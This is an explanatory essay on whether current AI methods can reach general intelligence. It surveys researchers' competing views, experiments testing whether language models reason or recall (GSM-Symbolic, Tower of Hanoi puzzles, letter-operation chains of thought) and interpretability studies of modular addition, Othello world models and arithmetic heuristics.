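Researchers who agree that something is missing often disagree about what it is. The AAAI result is equally compatible with Yann LeCun's views and with several that he rejects, although Fortune (2025) presented it as support for him. LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company.

LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, a component that predicts what state the world will be in after an action. In a 2022 position paper, he described a system that plans by trying out actions in such a model. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is an action, the model $f$ predicts

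$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

and the system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted results have the lowest total cost. The states are simplified summaries instead of complete images. A robot preparing an infusion would predict whether the solution stays sterile, and ignore the reflections on the glass.

He thinks language models lack this ability because text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about two megabytes a second. That makes roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much as the training text of a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since most of what a child sees is repetitive and children born blind also develop general intelligence. According to the chapter on embodied systems in AAAI's report, text does also omit everyday common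 sense, but passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act either.

A language model that could plan and carry out unfamiliar physical work as well as a person, without a separate world model, would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Evidence that networks form a usable world model as a by-product of predicting text would also weaken it, and researchers look for this by examining the networks' internal workings.

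Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that developers should combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules that contain variables. For example, a rule that multiplies a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram works for any weight, however unusual. He has argued for more than two decades that neural networks generalise well near their training examples but poorly beyond them, because nothing guarantees that they will treat a new value the way they treated the old ones.

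Many of AAAI's respondents seem to share at least part of this view. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require AI to be at least 50% symbolic. It isn't clear what "50% symbolic" measures, since a system could do almost all its computation in a neural network and still depend on one symbolic program for the decisive step. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

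Marcus would be wrong if a network without symbolic tools learned rules from examples and reliably applied them to cases of a different kind. The test is much less clear when models use tools. In 2025 Marcus claimed vindication because leading models did better when they could write and run computer code, which is symbolic. Someone who regards running code as part of current methods would count the same result as a success for those methods, so the two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about who was right.

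François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. He thinks current systems mostly apply stored skills and need program synthesis, the ability to assemble a new program for each unfamiliar task. Blind search for such a program is impractical because even ten steps, with 50 possible operations at each, allow $50^{10}$ programs, or almost 100 quadrillion. If a neural network could narrow each step to three promising operations, only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, would remain. Chollet therefore wants networks to guide the search instead of replacing it.

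A network that learned unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do, without search, would be evidence against Chollet's view. High scores alone are not enough, because a developer can achieve them with enormous amounts of practice or computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles from 2019 to 2025, concludes that neither scaling nor new mechanisms will be enough alone, and that the best systems combine learned knowledge with search. But a model that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers is arguably searching already, so current methods may have some of what Chollet says they lack, even without a separate program synthesiser.

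### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is hard to classify by AAAI's question because he could doubt "current approaches" while remaining very confident in the value of more computation. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which advocates of scaling often quote, he argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers language models a dead end because they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

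Sutton thinks language models are missing the ability to learn continually from experience. A pharmacist who moves to a new ward soon learns which doctors write ambiguous orders, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes and reread them, but researchers disagree about whether that counts as learning. Sutton also thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. A model that began with human text and then learned on the job would contradict that view if it outperformed systems that had learned from experience alone. A model with fixed parameters that adapted to new jobs as well as people do would be even stronger evidence against his position.

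Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks the field needs new ideas. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and may win contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. In his view, this is why models can do extremely well on tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary work. He thinks models need a better way of generalising from little experience, but he has not said publicly how to build it. If more training of the present kind closed the gap between test scores and useful work, there would be little reason to think a new method was necessary.

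Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is less sceptical. Around the start of 2026, he said that AGI would probably require one or two more breakthroughs, and he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses. He thinks scaling is at least a key part of AGI and possibly all of it, so he should not be very surprised if scaling proves to be enough. It would count more against his view if several of these weaknesses persisted after developers had tried many new ideas, because that would suggest that far more than one or two breakthroughs were missing.

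### The case that current methods largely suffice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that developers already have most of what they need. He told Patel in February 2026 that progress depends mainly on computation, plenty of varied data, long enough training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. On this view, reinforcement learning is another kind of training that developers can scale. He also suggested that models might not need to learn continually on the job, because broad training and a lot of text to consult during a task could provide most of the same benefits.

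Both sides can use the same evidence. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, found that a language model's prediction error $L$ falls with training computation $C$ according to a power law:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Multiplying the computation by ten therefore lowers the error by about 11%. *Position* cites this work as evidence of an approaching bottleneck, because each such improvement requires ten times as much computation as the one before. An optimist can reply that the improvements continued across a huge range of computation, and that a small fall in average error may let a model complete a task it previously failed. The formula describes errors in predicting text, so researchers can't use it to predict which kinds of work a model will be able to do.

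Amodei has said he is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. If reinforcement learning kept making models better at mathematics and programming but had little effect on such tasks, that would count against his view. A long plateau despite much more computation and data would be stronger evidence against it. Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers still lack good ways to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples, so even a clear success may not persuade everyone.

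Amodei's financial interest in AI is a reason to be cautious about his judgement. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Fortune that companies have made large investments that "have to pay off". But LeCun and Sutskever also run companies, and Chollet co-founded one to work on program synthesis, so they have a financial interest in believing that the leading companies have missed something. Financial interest doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute, though it may make all four more confident than they should be.

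### Expecting both a breakthrough and early AGI

Researchers can believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. Hassabis gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030 while expecting that one or two ideas were still missing. The Cybernews poll suggests that other researchers also hold both beliefs. Of its 103 respondents, 23 said AGI exists, 45 expected it within five years and 54 said it requires a breakthrough. If nobody who said AGI exists also said it requires a breakthrough, the 54 must be among the other 80 respondents. Only 35 of those 80 did not expect AGI within five years, so at least 19 of the 54 must have expected it by then.

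A simple calculation shows how someone could reasonably hold both beliefs. Suppose she sees a 25% chance that current methods are enough and, if they are, an 80% chance of AGI within six years. She also thinks that important ideas appear about once every seven years on average, which is roughly the time between the transformer in 2017 and the first widely used reasoning models in 2024. If the ideas arrive independently, the chance of at least one in six years is $1-e^{-6/7}$, or 58%. The chance of at least two is only 21%. Leaving aside the time it takes to develop an idea, her overall probability of AGI within six years is

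$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.58 \approx 0.63$$

if the alternative to current methods being enough is that one idea is missing. If two are missing, it falls to about 0.36. In both cases she thinks a breakthrough is probably necessary, but the number of missing ideas determines whether she also considers AGI likely within six years.

AI systems might help produce the necessary ideas sooner. METR estimated that AI could be responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but considered the figure uncertain, according to Știrile ProTV. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely by itself. Sarma and colleagues report that some sceptics think only people can make the necessary conceptual leaps. If so, faster experiments would shorten the wait less.

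Conversely, someone may think that current methods are enough in principle but still expect AGI late because of the cost of chips, electricity and data. *From AGI to ASI* makes a similar point about the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, which may depend mainly on whether developers can keep scaling for long enough. A researcher who expects such delays could tell Cybernews that no breakthrough is needed and still give a later date for AGI than Hassabis does.

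## Tests of whether models reason or recall

Many researchers who doubt current methods think language models mostly recall patterns and seldom reason. Several groups have run experiments to test this. An older argument, if sound, would make the experiments unnecessary, because it concludes that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

### The argument from form and meaning

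*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) set out the argument, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave it a slogan. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how probable they are, without regard to meaning. Much of the 2021 paper is about the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models and about carelessly assembled training data.

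*Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of characters or words. It defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what someone intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a drug or a kidney. The paper argues that a language model cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because the text contains the forms but neither the intentions nor the things they concern.

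Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. After listening long enough, the octopus can imitate one of them in small talk. But it has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out of a pile of objects, however well it uses the word.

Critics have disputed every step of the argument. Some argue that text does contain information about what words refer to, because relations between words mirror relations between things. Someone who read thousands of travel reports could work out which cities are close together, then match their names to the dots on an unlabelled map. A sceptic can answer that the reader still needs the map. Other critics argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its connections to other concepts, rather than mainly in what it refers to, and that text contains many of these connections. For example, people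 who have never seen colours can still use colour words sensibly.

The simplest reply is that the leading systems are no longer trained only on form. Developers also train them on images and with reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

Even a sound version of the argument would not settle the forecasts, because they are about performance. Bender and Koller call large language models "undoubtedly useful", and a system could lack meaning in their sense and still do all of a pharmacist's desk work. But the octopus example does imply that imitation should fail in situations unlike those in the earlier conversations, and researchers can test that.

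### One school problem, changed five ways

In the basic experiment, researchers take a problem that a model can solve and change its names, numbers or length while keeping its logic. A general procedure works equally well on both versions, but a stored answer doesn't.

A small fall in accuracy can hide a lot of recall. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share $m$ of the original questions and solves any other question with probability $s$. Its accuracy is $A = m + (1-m)s$ on the original questions and $s$ on the changed ones, so

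$$m = \frac{A-s}{1-s}$$

If accuracy falls from 87% to 79%, $m$ is about 38%. The fall is only 8 points because the model would have solved most of the stored questions anyway. This estimate assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which researchers have to check.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, ran the experiment on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also added or removed clauses. In a separate set, they inserted remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. One of their questions, about the price of a phone call, shows how the changes work:

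| Version | Question | Answer in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | A call costs 60 cents a minute, and 50 cents a minute after the first 10 minutes. What does a 60-minute call cost? | 6 + 25 = 31 |
| New numbers (illustrative) | The price is 80 cents, then 40 cents after 15 minutes, and the call lasts 40 minutes. | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| One clause removed | The price stays at 60 cents. | 36 |
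| One clause added | After 25 minutes the price drops again, to 30 cents. | 6 + 7.5 + 10.5 = 24 |
| Two clauses added | Bills over 10 dollars also get a 25% discount. | 24 × 0.75 = 18 |
| Irrelevant remark (illustrative) | The caller talks about the weather for five of the minutes. | 31 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, the newest of which were OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. The percentages of correct answers for four of them were:

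| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in GSM8K questions slightly lowered most models' scores and barely affected GPT-4o's. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data, which would explain the drop. They also found it suspicious that scores varied across the 50 versions, since every version required the same reasoning.

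Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied that chance alone would produce such variation. If Gemma2-9b-it had a 79.1% chance of solving each question independently, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses. But they conceded that their results are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions. They also admitted that people make some mistakes, and said they believed the number was very small, though they did not test any pupils.

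Extra clauses made the small models much less accurate. Training one small model on 10,000 questions with one extra clause made it slightly better at such questions but worse at questions with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that more training data would not help models reason. In their own tests, however, o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none, which is evidence against a general limit.

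The strongest part of the study is the test that adds irrelevant remarks to math questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question, without the remark, mostly didn't help.

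Some of the irrelevant remarks would probably mislead people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items. Many pupils might do the same, because they learn that every sentence in a school problem matters. The results for 2024 models are now mostly of historical interest. Newer models' work in research mathematics suggests that an extra clause about phone charges would no longer lead them to a wrong answer, but it is little evidence of how easily irrelevant remarks in general cause them to make mistakes.

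### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, four of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic and two colleagues changed the size of problems instead of their wording. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
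- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces swap sides along a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The Tower of Hanoi needs at least $2^n-1$ moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The minimum for Checker Jumping grows much more slowly, as $(n+1)^2-1$.

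The main comparison was between models that write out long workings before they answer and versions of the same models that don't. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, models that didn't write out long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

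Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Puzzles that needed more moves weren't always harder for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, yet failed an 11-move river crossing with three pairs, usually making an error by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples to recall.

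A sudden collapse is not in itself a sign of recall, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a solver has a constant chance $e$ of an error on each move and never corrects one, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$(1-e)^{2^n-1}$$

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an error on about one move in 150. At that rate it would solve 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. The accuracy of a system that followed the right procedure but was only 99.3% reliable at each move would therefore collapse in much the same way. However, a constant error rate can't easily explain the shorter workings, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve.

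### Which objections hold

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote. It makes three main objections.

One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a fifteen-disk solution takes roughly 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to avoid long answers, as one did when it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete answers, but not illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came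 around move 40 or 50.

The objection about river crossings is correct. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted failures on these puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles from their revised version because "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem. Their findings for three pairs still hold, because that crossing can be solved.

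Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. He concludes that they understand the algorithm and fail only at writing out the moves. But the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Success is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, as is a high score on familiar benchmark questions.

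Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting models use tools would reveal nothing about the models' own reasoning. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the network works. It matters less for forecasts of HLMI, because the definition rules out help from people but allows software.

### Reruns in smaller steps

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers caused the failures by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

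Their river-crossing results were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro took as many as 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of the solution alone evidently did not cause the difficulty. The large crossings may be easy because repeating one simple routine solves them.

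Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini then had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, with up to twelve disks. Repeated votes can remove most errors of this kind. Suppose there are only two candidate moves, and the model keeps answering until one is ahead by $t$ votes. If its answers are independent, the right move wins with probability

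$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^t}$$

If each vote has an 8% chance of being wrong and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the correct answer wins 99.93% of the time. With an error rate of 60%, it wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

In Checker Jumping, the models almost never failed on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. When o4-mini chose each move by voting, it never solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that the consequences could expose a bad move. Its success rate rose to 76%, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces a side, which take 323 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had seen models collapse at 24 moves.

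The collapse at 24 moves was not a lasting limit, but overcoming it took a supplied strategy and software that split up the work. The few difficult moves are harder to explain if the models simply follow the rule they were given. These moves differed from model to model, which suggests that each model's training left gaps in different places. That is consistent with the models having learned patterns that cover most positions but not all.

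### Chains of thought on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the leading models were trained on, so it is hard to tell which puzzles are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own small models from scratch. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its answer.

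Researchers trained models on two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, which can be the same one twice, so there are four possible combinations. The string after the first step is the working. Models that had practised a given combination got it right every time. Models trained on three of the combinations got 0.01% of answers right on the fourth, although they had practised both operations.

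Some models had been trained only to shift letters along the alphabet and then move the first letter. When asked to reverse the order, they still wrote out the steps in the order they had learned. Their final answers were all correct, but only because the order doesn't affect the result. Checking only the answers would therefore have wrongly suggested that the models could follow the new instruction.

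Changing the length had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Stray symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when they appeared among the letters or the names of the operations.

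Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training data. They also derive a bound on the error $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1, which in simplified form is

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much the test questions differ from the training ones. This is an upper limit, so it shows that good performance is no longer guaranteed on unfamiliar questions, not that performance must get worse. Column addition satisfies the same bound and makes no errors at any length.

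Some of their tests were also impossible. In the most extreme one, the models had never seen the second operation, only its label, so no person could have worked out what it meant either. The test with three practised combinations is much fairer, because someone who had learned both operations could easily apply one of them twice.

The results may not carry over to large models. Zhao and colleagues trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their letter puzzles and saw similar declines. But these models had also learned the puzzles from the same narrow set of examples. With only two operations and a handful of combinations, a model can easily do well in training by storing each combination. That is much harder with the huge variety of tasks commercial models learn from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's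 training data, and that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language.

They also found that a model could quickly learn an unseen combination from new examples making up only around 0.015% of the data. A system that needs so few examples could soon fill many of its gaps, provided someone notices them, though a sceptic can say that the model still needed examples of everything.

### When a failure is evidence of recall

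How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on how often a system that does follow a procedure would fail in the same conditions:

$$\frac{P(\text{recall}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{procedure}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{procedure})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{recall})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{procedure})}$$

The failure rate of people who understand a task gives a rough estimate of how often a system that reasons would fail it. Suppose a system that relies on recall would fail the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time. If 5% of people who know the method also fail, a model's failure multiplies the odds that it relies on recall by 19. If 80% of them fail, it multiplies those odds by only 1.2. The conditions have to match, so each person would get a pencil and paper, no computer, and a single attempt at the 1,023 moves. Neither Apple study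 includes such a comparison.

Without a control for the puzzle's length, a failure on a long puzzle mainly shows that a model is unreliable over many steps. That still matters for forecasts, since a system that makes an error every 150 steps can't do long jobs unsupervised. But better checking might fix this unreliability, whereas an inability to handle unfamiliar cases might need a new method.

*The Illusion of Thinking* provides better evidence in its comparison of two editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, than in its puzzles. People scored higher on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 edition, which suggests that the newer questions were easier, but the models scored lower. The most likely explanation is that the training data included some of the 2024 questions, which had been public for longer. The entrants change each year, however, so their scores are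 an imperfect measure of difficulty. When people also fail a puzzle, making it longer is unlikely to show whether a model is reasoning, and researchers may learn more by examining what the network computes as it produces its answer.

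## What is found inside the models

Test scores may not reveal whether a network has stored patterns or learned a procedure, so researchers also examine its internal calculations. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Researchers can record these activations and change some of them mid-calculation.

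Researchers often begin with a probe, a small separate program trained to estimate something from the network's activations, such as which squares of a game board are occupied. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, since even an untrained network's activations carry traces of its input. Researchers therefore change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's output changes to match. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a network as having a world model only if researchers can recover a property of the underlying world from its activations and those activations help cause its predictions. This definition is weaker than LeCun's, which requires the model to predict the results of actions.

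### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a tiny transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint of its size or order. Training led it to represent each number $a$ as a rotation through the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. To add two numbers, it combines their rotations using two standard identities:

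$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum, because the angle $w(a+b-c)$ is then a whole number of turns.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. When $k = 14$, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

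The network learned this method in training, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out by studying the trained network. They then tested their explanation by altering the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units) in the network's main processing layer with the formulas their explanation implied, and accuracy didn't change. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, so the method is not unique to transformers.

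### From storing answers to calculating them

The network started using circles only later in training. Early on, it got all its training sums right but failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The underlying change was gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by testing the network at each stage without the five frequencies and with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network stored answers and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed the circle method and began to rely on it even for sums it had already stored, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly improved. That accuracy jumped only afterward, when the stored answers faded.

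The main cause was weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It favours solutions that work with small parameters, and the circle method needs smaller parameters than storing thousands of sums does. Without weight decay or a similar restriction, the network never generalised. The amount of data mattered too, because with enough examples the network improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) likewise notes that smaller training sets make grokking slower and harder, especially for more complex formulas.

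This is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks trained on examples can only store them. But the procedure works only for the 113 numbers the network has symbols for, and its designers chose a task with one exact rule and no exceptions.

### A board the network was never shown

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs it encloses. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of moves, with each square represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols. It received no rules and no picture of the board.

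The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have done this by memorising whole games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Their best probe could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They then altered the activations so that the probe gave a different reading for one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked just as well on positions that can't arise in a legal game, which the network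 could not have seen in training.

Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they succeed if researchers label each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour. The first researchers had used colour labels and so missed the network's simple record of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that these models had also learned the layout of the board.

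Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks use the board when they learn something new, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that bases what it learns on the board should make the same prediction for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and often different predictions for different positions.

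The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. The trained one was especially likely to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

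Their other results better support the idea of an internal board. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Learning to predict legal moves helped it answer a different question about the board, even though it didn't organise everything it learned later around the board.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

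Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had never seen, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law:

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

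Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's force predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

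The failure is less surprising given what the network had to predict. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's geometry, which predates Newton's explanation, is enough to predict positions on such an orbit. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the further training. The network also failed to recover Newton's law when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. Near-perfect prediction evidently doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the law behind the data, particularly when a simpler description predicts just as well.

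A small test of OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that reading about Newton's law of gravity isn't always enough for a model to apply it. Each model received the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems and ten true force values per system, but the prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor, although their training text surely included the law. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

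### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic from the sums in ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They ran a model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then inserted the saved activations into the calculation for 226 − 68, one component at a time. If this made the model more likely to answer 38, that component helped determine the answer.

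In the later layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as an even first number.

Together, rules like these can single out an answer that none of them calculates. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising sums and using a robust algorithm.

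The researchers tested the explanation by switching off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia, from different stages of its training. The rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and no general method replaced them later, unlike in the modular-addition network.

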